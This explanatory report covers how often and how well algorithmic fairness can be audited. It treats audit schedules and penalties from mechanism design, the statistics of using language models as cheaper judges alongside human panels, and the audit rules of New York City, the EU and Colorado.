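Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, consider a planner who gives a resource to one of K participants in every round. For example, the departments of a non-profit might share a computing cluster. Each department reports how useful the cluster would be that day, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the highest report wins. Departments don't pay for the cluster, so each is tempted to exaggerate. The planner can audit the winner afterwards to learn the true value, and bans anyone caught exaggerating from all future rounds.

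A department that exaggerates gains at most 1 in that round. If it expects to gain 0.3 per round and 5,000 rounds remain, it would lose 1,500 if excluded, so an audit probability of 1 in 1,500 is enough to deter it from exaggerating. With ten rounds left, it would lose only 3, and the probability has to be 1 in 3. With three rounds left, even a certain audit may not be enough.

The required probability is thus proportional to 1 divided by the number of rounds left. Adding this up over the whole run gives

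1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T,

which is close to ln T, or about 9.8 for 10,000 rounds and 14.4 for a million. This is why the expected number of audits grows only as log T.

The planner doesn't know in advance how much each department stands to lose, so it estimates this from how often the department wins, auditing every win while it collects the data. Departments may object to an estimate, and they have good reason to when it is wrong. If the planner overestimates how often a department wins, it audits that department too rarely and the department's exaggerations hurt the others, while an underestimate subjects the department to too many audits.

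The full mechanism needs on the order of K³ log(T)/c audits, where at least one participant always gains c or more from winning. The total loss compared with always choosing the best winner is at most K², however long the run. With a fixed audit probability p, the planner makes pT audits and the loss is at most K(K − 1)/p. The table uses the mechanism's formula for the audit probability with three equally successful departments and c = 0.5, and it excludes the audits for the initial estimates.

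| Method | Audits, 10,000 rounds | Audits, 1 million rounds | Loss at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probability of 10 percent | 1,000 | 100,000 | 60 |
| Fixed probability of 67 percent | 6,700 | 670,000 | 9 |
| Adaptive | about 1,100 | about 2,200 | 9 |

Over 10,000 rounds, the adaptive mechanism therefore still audits about one round in nine. More than half of these audits are in the last 1,000 rounds, when departments have little left to lose.

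Dai and colleagues prove that no department has a reason to abandon this mostly honest behaviour as long as the others stick to it. For the adaptive mechanism, they don't rule out that the departments settle into a worse pattern. They also show that the planner needs at least a constant number of audits to keep losses low, but whether it needs log T is open.

### How large the penalty has to be

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, April 2026) studies penalties in a setting without many future rounds. Applicants for a benefit report their circumstances, and an agency audits some of the reports. Das, Yu and Zhang assume that the penalty for a false report is at least as large as the payment, so nobody would lie if they were certain to be audited.

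In one example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. The penalty for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4. Someone entitled to 1 expects 2 − 4p from lying, where p is the probability of an audit, and so gains by lying if p is below one quarter. Everyone claims the higher payment below that threshold and is honest above it. The agency's benefit per applicant, net of audit costs, jumps from about 0.25 to almost 1.9 at the threshold, so slightly too few audits can be nearly worthless.

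Suppose there are 1,000 applicants. If they are honest, only 500 claim the higher payment, and auditing a quarter of those claims takes 125 audits. But if the other 500 lie and claim it too, 125 audits are spread over 1,000 claims, and the chance that a claim is audited falls to one eighth. Applicants then gain by lying, so none of the liars has a reason to stop. To prevent this, the agency must be able to carry out more than 250 audits, even though it will need only about 125 if the threat of an audit keeps applicants honest.

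Raising the penalty from 4 to 8 would halve all these numbers. Das and colleagues prove that a higher penalty never makes the agency worse off in their model. They also find that the agency gains nothing by adjusting its audit probabilities to the reports it receives, if each audit has a fixed cost and penalties rise no faster than payments in percentage terms. Dai and colleagues do find large gains from adaptive audits, but those gains come from adjusting to how much each participant still has to lose, which doesn't change in a model with a single decision.

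### Why fairness audits may need more

A lender that could profit from an unfair policy is in a similar position to these applicants. Suppose the policy earns the lender an extra $1,000 per round, and the regulator charges a $100,000 fine for every violation that an audit finds. If an audit always finds the violation, the regulator has to audit at least 1 percent of rounds, or 100 out of 10,000, for the expected fines to cancel the extra profit. But that figure depends on conditions that fairness audits often don't meet.

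The models by Dai and colleagues and by Das and colleagues mostly assume that an audit reveals the truth, though Dai and colleagues extend their analysis to some imperfect audits. An auditor can check someone's savings against bank records, but a panel may disagree about whether two applicants are similar, and a gap in approval rates doesn't show up in a single decision. If an audit finds an existing violation only 20 percent of the time, the regulator needs 500 audits instead of 100. If it also finds a violation in 5 percent of fair rounds, an honest lender sometimes pays the fine too. Honesty then reduces the chance of a fine by only 15 percentage points per audit, so the regulator needs about 670 audits.

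The penalty also has to be large and certain. With a fine of $10,000, the same imperfect audits would have to cover 67 percent of rounds, and with a fine of $5,000, even auditing every round wouldn't be enough. Permanent exclusion is a strong threat against a department that wants to use a computing cluster, but a regulator may hesitate to close a bank over one unfair decision. A lender that plans to leave the market soon would also lose little from exclusion.

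Most importantly, the threat of punishment works only on someone who knows when they are breaking the rules. A department knows whether it is exaggerating, but a lender that learns from auditors doesn't know their standard of similarity, and many of its violations are honest mistakes. A high fine doesn't teach it that standard and may lead it to treat everyone alike, which would make its decisions much less accurate. To do better, the lender still has to ask the auditors, and the fine doesn't reduce the number of questions it needs to ask.

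## Replacing human auditors with models

A lender that can't avoid using auditors can look for cheaper ones, such as language models. A model can compare two loan applications in seconds and run without breaks. But its answers are useful only to the extent that they match what people would have said, and checking that requires human judgements.

### What a judgement costs

To audit all 10,000 rounds, the panel of five must make 9.5 million comparisons, which takes about 26,400 hours at ten seconds each. At an assumed wage of $36 an hour, each comparison costs 10 cents and the whole run costs $950,000. Lawyers would cost several times as much.

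The price of model judgements has changed quickly. For *JudgeLM* (2023), a project that trained models to judge other models' answers, researchers spent about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgements, or 4 cents each. At that price, the lender would pay $380,000, still 40 percent of the human cost. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes model judges as "orders of magnitude cheaper" than people. If a model judgement costs a hundredth of the human price, the lender pays 0.1 cents per comparison and $9,500 for the run.

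### Correcting a model with a few human judgements

Model judges have systematic biases, such as a preference for longer answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* shows that nobody can detect such a bias from the model's comparisons alone, because the verdict is the same whether an answer is better or merely fits the bias. Detecting the bias therefore requires some trusted human labels.

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses a small number of human labels to correct a large number of model judgements. Suppose the lender wants to know what share of pairs its panel would object to. It has the model judge N pairs, and has both the panel and the model judge another n pairs. The estimate is

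model's objection rate on the N pairs + (panel's rate − model's rate on the n shared pairs).

For example, the verdicts on n = 1,000 shared pairs might be as follows:

| | Model objects | Model accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel objects | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Panel accepts | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The model flags 12 percent of these pairs and the panel flags 10 percent, so the model's rate is 2 percentage points too high. If the model flags 12.5 percent of another 100,000 pairs, subtracting those 2 points gives a corrected estimate of 10.5 percent. When both sets of pairs are random samples, this estimate is right on average, however biased the model is.

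Its variance is

Var(m)/N + Var(m − h)/n,

where m and h are the model's and the panel's verdicts, with 1 for an objection and 0 otherwise. Model judgements are cheap, so the lender can make N large and the first term small. The second term depends on how often the model and the panel disagree. In the example, Var(m − h) is 0.060, while the variance of the panel's verdicts alone is 0.090. The 1,000 human judgements are therefore as informative as about 1,480 would be without the model.

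With a poor model, the correction can add more noise than it removes. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe the standard remedy, which is a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the panel's own rate. With the best weight, the result is never less precise than the panel's rate alone. The saving factor, by which the model multiplies the value of each human judgement, is then at most

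1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the model's verdicts and the panel's. It approaches this limit as N grows.

| Correlation ρ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest saving factor | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10.3 |

In the example, ρ is 0.70, and the 1,000 human judgements give an estimate as precise as about 1,930 would alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimate from the same random samples of yes-or-no verdicts can be more precise. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which it equates with a gain of about 1.5 times.

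A high rate of agreement can be misleading. If the panel objects to 5 percent of pairs and a program objects to a random 5 percent, they agree on 90.5 percent of pairs, but the correlation is zero and the program saves no human work. This problem is particularly relevant to fairness audits because violations are usually rare.

The method also corrects only an average. It helps an auditor measure how common violations are, but it doesn't identify which 40 of the model's 120 objections are mistaken. A learner that adjusts its policy after each report needs that information.

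### How to split a budget

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, calculate how much of a budget should go to each kind of auditor. In their scheme, the model judges every sampled pair, and a person also judges it with probability p. The best choice is

p = √( (cₘ/cₕ) · E/(V − E) ),

where cₘ and cₕ are the prices of a model judgement and a human one, V is the variance of the human verdicts, and E is the average squared difference between the model's score and the human verdict. If E is too close to V, the formula no longer applies and people should judge every pair.

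The lender can reduce E by turning the model's verdicts into probabilities. The panel agreed with 80 of the model's 120 objections, so an objection becomes a probability of 0.67. The panel objected to 20 of the 880 pairs that the model accepted, so an acceptance becomes 0.02. This lowers E from 0.060 to 0.046. With V = 0.090 and prices of 0.1 and 10 cents, p is about 10 percent.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also let p vary from case to case. For each case, p should be proportional to the square root of the squared error the lender expects, capped at 1. In the example, people then check 23 percent of the model's objections and 7 percent of its acceptances. The table shows what the lender gets for $100, assuming it already knows how often the model is wrong.

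| Method | Model judgements | Human judgements | Cost of the same precision with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0 | 1,000 | $100 |
| Same p for every pair | 8,900 | 910 | $162 |
| Higher p where the model is less reliable | 10,000 | 900 | $207 |

Although a model judgement costs a hundredth as much as a human one, about 90 percent of the budget still goes to human auditors. At GPT-4's 2023 price of 4 cents, the lender would do better to spend the whole budget on human auditors.

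In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used a cheap judge and an expensive one to estimate how often GPT-4 gave better answers than Claude 2.1. Their method needed about 40 percent of the usual budget to achieve a typical error of 5 percentage points. But both judges were models. The expensive one was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the researchers had trained the cheap one to predict its verdicts. In a test with human labels, combining both kinds of judge still helped, but deliberately choosing which cases people should check was hardly better than picking them at random.

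*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) similarly recommends planning a study to collect more human ratings for the kinds of cases where the model predicts them poorly. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the calculation to several models with different prices.

### When a model can at most halve the human work

Dorner and colleagues show that the saving factor can't exceed 2 if the judge scores cases correctly no more often than the system it judges succeeds at its task. They also assume that every case has a correct yes-or-no score and that the judge gets it right at least half the time. Under these conditions, ρ² is at most one half.

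In a fairness audit, the system succeeds on a pair if there is no violation. If the panel would object to 10 percent of pairs, the limit applies to any model that misjudges between 10 and 50 percent of all pairs. Suppose a model finds all ten violations among 100 pairs but also objects to ten fair pairs. It judges 90 percent of the pairs correctly, but ρ² is only 0.44 and the saving factor is 1.8.

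The model in the earlier example misjudges only 6 percent of pairs, so the limit of 2 doesn't apply to it. For such cases, Dorner and colleagues prove a looser limit of 2/ε, where ε is the judge's error rate divided by the system's. Here ε is 0.6 and the limit is 3.3, well above the actual factor of 1.95.

As the lender's policy improves, the model has to be more accurate to be worth using. When only 1 percent of pairs are violations, a model that judges 99 percent of pairs correctly can at most halve the work humans do. Model auditors may therefore save the least human work when the policy is nearly fair, which is when human auditors spend most of their time confirming that nothing is wrong.

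The proof also requires a random sample and an unbiased estimate. An audit can get around the limit by checking some cases more often than others, or by using a judge whose task is much easier than the system's. In tests with exam questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found factors above 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts also raised the factor slightly above 2 for a model a little weaker than the judge.

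More recent measurements are less encouraging. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied judges of AI agents that carry out tasks such as using websites or fixing software. The table shows the average of the largest possible saving factors.

| Quantity to estimate | Web agents | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's success rate | 1.64 | 1.13 |
| Difference between two agents | 1.30 | 1.08 |

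The saving is smaller for differences between two agents because they tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks, so few tasks distinguish them. A lender that compares its old policy with a new one would probably face the same problem, since most pairs will get similar treatment under both.

Li also found that a judge's error rate depends on whose work it judges. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2 and 69 percent of failed solutions, depending on which of 35 coding agents wrote them, and was more likely to accept failures by stronger agents. When Li corrected a new agent's scores with the judge's error rates on its predecessor, the average error in comparing the two agents rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that a correction may not work equally well for all the models in a comparison. If the lender changes its policy every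 round, it can't safely correct this month's model judgements with last month's human labels.

### Predicting what people consider fair

The saving depends on how well a model predicts human verdicts, and people often disagree about fairness. The annotators in Shah's study, for instance, agreed only moderately about which defendants were similar.

An early attempt to predict individual auditors used answers from 400 crowd workers, who each read short descriptions of 50 defendants and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. *On Learning and Enforcing Latent Assessment Models using Binary Feedback* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2022) found that logistic regression, a simple statistical model, could predict the answers of 249 workers with more than 80 percent accuracy. That may be a low threshold, because always guessing "no" is 80 percent accurate for a worker who says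 "no" 80 percent of the time.

The workers were also inconsistent. Telukunta and Nadendla grouped defendants with the same recorded characteristics, such as age group and number of earlier offences. No worker gave matching answers within every group, though most did in 80 to 90 percent of groups. The workers were predicting crime rather than judging fairness, so the study is only indirect evidence about fairness auditors.

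In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models directly about fairness. Each of 150 people imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, and judged ten such divisions from that pirate's point of view. Seven language models answered each person's questions in the same order and matched that person's answers 55 to 67 percent of the time. Phi-4, a small model, matched most often, while the newest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, matched 61 percent of the time.

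If a person and a model each accept half of all shares and agree 61 percent of the time, the correlation is 0.22 and the saving factor is only 1.05. Some of the mismatch arises because people disagree with one another. The models did best where people agreed, but those are also the cases where a lender least needs a panel.

Most of the models were stricter than people. When asked whether their share was acceptable, people said yes 73 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 30 percent. When asked whether they would rather swap with another pirate, people kept their share 31 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 26 percent. The wording of an audit query can greatly affect the result, more so for people than for this model.

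Han and colleagues also trained two models on the human answers. One learned to give the most common answer instead of distinguishing fair from unfair shares, and the other became much less accurate on the questions about swapping. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of human data. Judging one's own share of treasure also differs from judging how a lender treats two strangers, so better evidence would have to come from real auditors' decisions.

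Models have shown bias when judging people. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested 16 models on legal cases and found inconsistent and biased judgements, with the strongest biases related to demographic details. Newer and larger models weren't significantly fairer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) scored judges on their susceptibility to twelve kinds of bias. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.2 overall, 71 percent lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo's 35.2, but its score for racial cues was only 41 percent lower, at 12.7 compared with 21.7. A lender can't assume that a model with less bias overall is free of the biases that matter most in a fairness audit.

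### A panel of models

The lender could replace its panel with five different models, hoping that they make different mistakes. Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The models judged how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people.

A standard formula converts k judges with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

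k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli measured φ = 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Five were worth about two, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. On two of the three sets of sentences, the best single model was clearly more accurate than the panel.

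In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 models were still worth only about two votes by this kind of measure. When they compared the models' answers with the full range of human answers, the 32 models were worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the task. In panels of five or seven models, replacing one or two of the most accurate with weaker ones that made different mistakes increased the panel's diversity and slightly improved its accuracy.

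Under a veto rule, correlated errors can leave many violations undetected. If five models each miss 20 percent of violations independently, the panel misses only about 0.03 percent. If correlation makes the five equivalent to two independent models, the panel misses about 4 percent.

Models that make similar judgments also do little to broaden the panel's standard of fairness. The lender could instruct one model to answer as a consumer advocate and another as a lawyer, but *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) cites evidence that models given such roles often predict human ratings poorly.

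### Whose standard the guarantee describes

The theorems on learning from auditors require the auditor, whether human or model, to judge each pair by a fixed distance. A language model may not meet this condition, because its verdicts can change with the wording of a question or from one run to the next. It might flag a gap of 0.30 and then accept a gap of 0.40 for the same pair.

The lender can avoid this by asking the model only for the distance between two applicants and using a computer to compare the gap with that distance. If the lender stores the distances, it can check every pair before making its decisions. The bounds then hold for the model's distance, which may differ from the panel's.

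Suppose the model's distance dₘ is never more than η above the distance dₚ of the panel's pivotal member. If a policy has no α-violation by the model's standard, then

π(x) − π(x′) ≤ dₘ(x, x′) + α ≤ dₚ(x, x′) + η + α,

so the policy is fair by the panel's standard with a tolerance of α + η. For the employee and the self-employed applicant, the lawyer is pivotal when the panel needs three objections, and she puts the distance at 0.30. If the model says 0.35, a tolerance of 0.05 becomes 0.10 for this pair. But if the model sees self-employment as a much greater difference and says 0.60, it accepts a gap of 0.65, while the panel objects to anything above 0.35. The lender could then treat such applicants unfairly in every round without a single objection.

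If the model's distance is too small, the lender may lose accuracy, but its regret can still look low because the benchmark policy must also meet the model's overly strict standard.

In the example with 1,000 shared pairs, the model accepts 20 pairs that the panel would object to. Even if the learner eliminates every violation the model flags, 2 percent of pairs remain unfair. By the earlier calculation for random pairs, at least 18 percent of rounds contain a violation. This share doesn't shrink as the run gets longer, and it may grow if the learner exploits the model's errors.

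The lender can look for such errors by having the human panel audit randomly chosen rounds. Auditing 100 rounds at 10 cents per comparison costs $9,500, as much as the model's audit of the entire run. If 18 percent of rounds contain a violation that the model misses, the panel should find about 18 such rounds. That is enough to show that the model's standard is wrong, but perhaps not enough to correct it for every kind of applicant.

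## Audit schedules and budgets in law and practice

Laws on automated decisions require audits far less often than the theorems on learning from auditors do. New York City requires one audit a year for hiring software, and the EU requires one a year for very large online platforms. The EU AI Act requires monitoring but sets no interval, and Colorado requires no audit.

### New York City's yearly bias audit

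New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that screens job applicants or employees up for promotion. An independent auditor must test the software for disparate impact, meaning whether it favours some groups over others, using the race, ethnicity and sex categories that large employers report to the federal government. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has been audited within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

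The audit consists mainly of two calculations, described in the text listed in the AGORA database as *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*. The selection rate is the share of a category's candidates whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected category. If a tool advances 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. The auditor calculates both figures for each sex, for each racial and ethnic group, and for combinations such as Asian women.

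Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 after publishing the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply.

This is a test of group fairness that doesn't compare pairs of similar candidates, so the auditor needs no panel and can process a year of decisions with a short program. One submission in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that such an audit treats every difference between groups as bias and ignores whether the scores are valid. It also asked how anyone could audit a new tool that has no past decisions. The final rule allows audits to use test data, which don't come from the tool's past use.

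The auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data. According to the National Law Review, the published summary must then justify the exclusion and give the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate. Readers can therefore calculate the missing ratio, though they may not learn much from so few people.

Several employers that use the same tool can also share an audit. CIO Dive reports that an employer with past data from the tool may rely on a shared audit only if it contributed those data. Pooling produces larger groups but can hide a problem at one employer. Suppose ten employers of equal size use a tool that advances 20 percent of men everywhere. Nine of them also advance 20 percent of women, and the tenth advances 10 percent. The pooled rate for women is 19 percent, which gives an impact ratio of 0.95, but the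 ratio at the tenth employer is 0.5.

The same thing can happen with different jobs at one company. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

### What gap such an audit could detect

Suppose an audit covers 10,000 candidates, of whom 5,000 belong to the most selected category. The table shows the smallest gap the auditor has an 80 percent chance of detecting, using a standard test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The impact ratio is in brackets.

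| Candidates in the smaller category | Top category selected 50% of the time | Top category selected 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points (0.72) | 7 points (about 0.3) |
| 200 | 10 points (0.80) | 5.5 points (0.45) |
| 1,000 | 4.8 points (0.90) | 2.8 points (0.72) |

With 10,000 candidates, the smallest category the auditor must include has 200 people. If the tool advances half of the top category, the audit can usually detect an impact ratio of 0.8, which US employers have long used as a warning sign. But many hiring tools are more selective. If the tool advances only 10 percent of the top category and 5 percent of the 200 candidates, the audit will miss the disparity about 30 percent of the time. At that selection rate for the top category, the auditor would need about 2,400 people in the smaller category to reliably detect a ratio of 0.8.

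The published ratios can also make a fair tool look unfair, because each one divides a group's rate by the highest group's rate, and the highest of many observed rates is partly due to chance. Seven racial and ethnic categories and two sexes make 14 groups. If each group has 200 candidates and the tool advances 10 percent of every group in the long run, the highest observed rate will typically be about 13.6 percent and the lowest about 6.4 percent, so the lowest impact ratio will be about 0.47 even though the tool is unbiased. With 1,000 candidates in each group, the lowest ratio will still be only about 0.72.

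An impact ratio therefore means little without the group sizes. The law does not require a margin of error or a significance test, but a reader with the counts can calculate both.

### Few published audits and weak enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer can decide that its software influences decisions too little to be covered by the law, and then it doesn't have to publish anything. An outsider can't distinguish that employer from one that ignores the law.

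The city agency had the same difficulty. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes how the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the Department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Department had particular trouble finding violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists complaint-handling problems and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

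According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies that the Department had already reviewed and found 17 potential violations, whereas the Department had found one. If all 17 were real, the Department detected about 6 percent of them.

A detection rate that low makes audits a much weaker deterrent. With the $100,000 fine from the earlier example, the regulator would have to audit about 17 percent of rounds instead of 1 percent.

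Enforcement may be improving. The Department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the Department has more money and staff, and predicts that it will enforce the laws it oversees more aggressively. More staff would help with employers that publish faulty audits, but finding employers that publish none requires a way to learn which software they use.

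### Yearly audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, as adopted in 2022, requires an independent audit at least once a year. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it would cover a large social network but hardly any lenders.

The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, including its duty to assess and reduce risks such as discrimination. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor then gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative opinion. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the company has one month to report how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

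These audits are much broader than New York's because the auditor examines procedures as well as data. For the same reason, they don't produce a fixed number of inspected decisions to compare with a sample-size formula. A company can have a sound procedure for assessing discrimination and still rank two similar users very differently on a particular day.

The audited company pays for the audit. To protect the auditor's independence, Article 37 bars fees that depend on the result, limits a firm to ten consecutive years of auditing the same company, and excludes firms that recently sold the company other services related to the matters under audit.

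### The EU AI Act sets no interval

The lender in the running example would be subject to the EU AI Act if it operated in Europe. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use, along with software that sorts CVs.

For most high-risk uses, the provider checks its own system's compliance. Under paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 43*, the assessment for points 2 to 8 of the Act's list of high-risk uses is based on "internal control" and involves no outside body. Those points cover credit scoring and hiring, among other uses.

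Once the system is in use, the European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, so that the provider can evaluate whether it still meets the requirements. This monitoring must be proportionate to the risk, but the article does not specify how often the provider must run a test or how small a gap the test must detect. Lenders and other financial institutions may build the monitoring into the risk controls that financial law already requires of them.

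A common template might have settled some of these questions. The Commission was originally supposed to adopt a binding one, but according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, it now only has to issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

The amendments are part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which legislators adopted on 8 July 2026. The regulation also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

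The start date of the monitoring duty is more complicated. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* postpones the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them, but not Article 72, which is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* therefore counts the duty as applying to some AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. For a lender, though, the duty probably starts in practice in December 2027, when the rule that makes its system high-risk and the requirements it has to monitor take effect.

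### Colorado replaced assessments with review on request

A 2024 Colorado law would have required companies using high-risk systems to assess the systems' impact every year and after substantial changes, but it never took effect. Businesses had criticised these duties, and the legislature replaced them with a law centred on disclosure and consumer rights, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision-making technology*. The governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

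The new law covers lending but requires no bias audit. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) lists duties to disclose the use of AI, show customers the data behind a refusal and let them correct errors. The lender has 30 days after a refusal to describe the software's role.

A refused applicant can also ask for a "meaningful human review". Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the relevant evidence, and must not simply default to the software's output. The lender appoints the reviewer and has to offer the review only as far as is "commercially reasonable".

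This is the closest any of these laws comes to human feedback on individual decisions, but it would be a poor substitute for a panel. The self-employed applicant from the earlier example knows that the lender refused him, but not that a similar employee had an approval probability of 0.8, so he can't complain about the gap. The reviewer looks only at his application and may well find the refusal reasonable.

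Suppose the lender refuses 100,000 of its 200,000 applicants and 1 percent of those refused ask for a review. At half an hour each, the 1,000 reviews take 500 hours, far less than the 26,400 hours for a panel in every round. But the reviewed cases aren't a random sample. People in the groups the lender treats worst may doubt that a complaint would help and seldom ask for a review, so the lender would learn least about those groups. The law also doesn't require the lender to use the outcomes to correct its policy.

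For at least three years, the lender must keep the records needed to show compliance, which may include version numbers and change logs. These records would help an auditor determine which policy was in force when someone applied. A lender that updates its policy every round would accumulate 10,000 versions in fourteen months.

The state attorney general enforces the law and must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. Until 2030, if a violation can be corrected, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to correct it before suing.

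California's new rules for automated decisions take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that businesses must generally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it, with exceptions for some uses in hiring and admissions. The rules cover only systems that replace human decision-making almost entirely, while Colorado's law also covers software that guides or assists a decision.

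### What audits cost

Official estimates usually cover the total cost of compliance, not just audits. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. It estimated that companies using such a system would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight.

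More recent figures are higher. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk uses. This too is the general cost of compliance, not the price of an audit.

A panel of five makes 950 comparisons in a round, which cost $95 at 10 cents each. The table below shows how many audited rounds each budget would pay for if a euro is worth about a dollar. The last column uses the formula for one audit per block when the lender sees all outcomes, with constants omitted.

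| Budget | What the estimate covers | Rounds a panel could audit | Ceiling on bad rounds out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €7,500 | verification, upper estimate | 79 | 3,400 |
| €40,400 | all compliance, upper estimate | 425 | 2,200 |
| $950,000 | a panel in every round | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Even a budget equal to the Commission's highest cost estimate for all compliance work would pay for a panel in only about 4 percent of rounds. With realistic constants, none of the ceilings in the table would limit anything in a run of this length.

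Statistical audits are much cheaper per decision. Once a lender has its decisions and the applicants' groups in one file, calculating approval rates every week costs little more than calculating them once a year. Most of the money goes to assembling reliable data and paying someone independent to check it.

### Who pays the auditor and who gets the data

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, surveyed 152 people in algorithmic auditing and interviewed ten of the field's leaders. They distinguish audits by a company's own staff, by contractors, and by outsiders who have no contract with the company. The "independent" audits in New York and under the Digital Services Act are mostly contractor audits, because the auditor works for a client who can hire someone else next year.

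Evidence from environmental auditing suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked matters a great deal. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, some plants were randomly assigned auditors who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution.

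A fairness auditor has more room to please a client than an auditor who measures smoke. She can pool several jobs, choose the period the data come from or leave out small categories without falsifying any numbers. More audits by the same paid auditor wouldn't correct this. If she reports only a tenth of the violations she finds, ten audits may reveal no more than one honest audit would.

Outside auditors have no client to please, but they often can't get the data. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied audits in finance, health and environmental protection and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable. They emphasise the institutions around an audit, such as those that give outsiders access, set standards for auditors and make sure someone acts on the findings.

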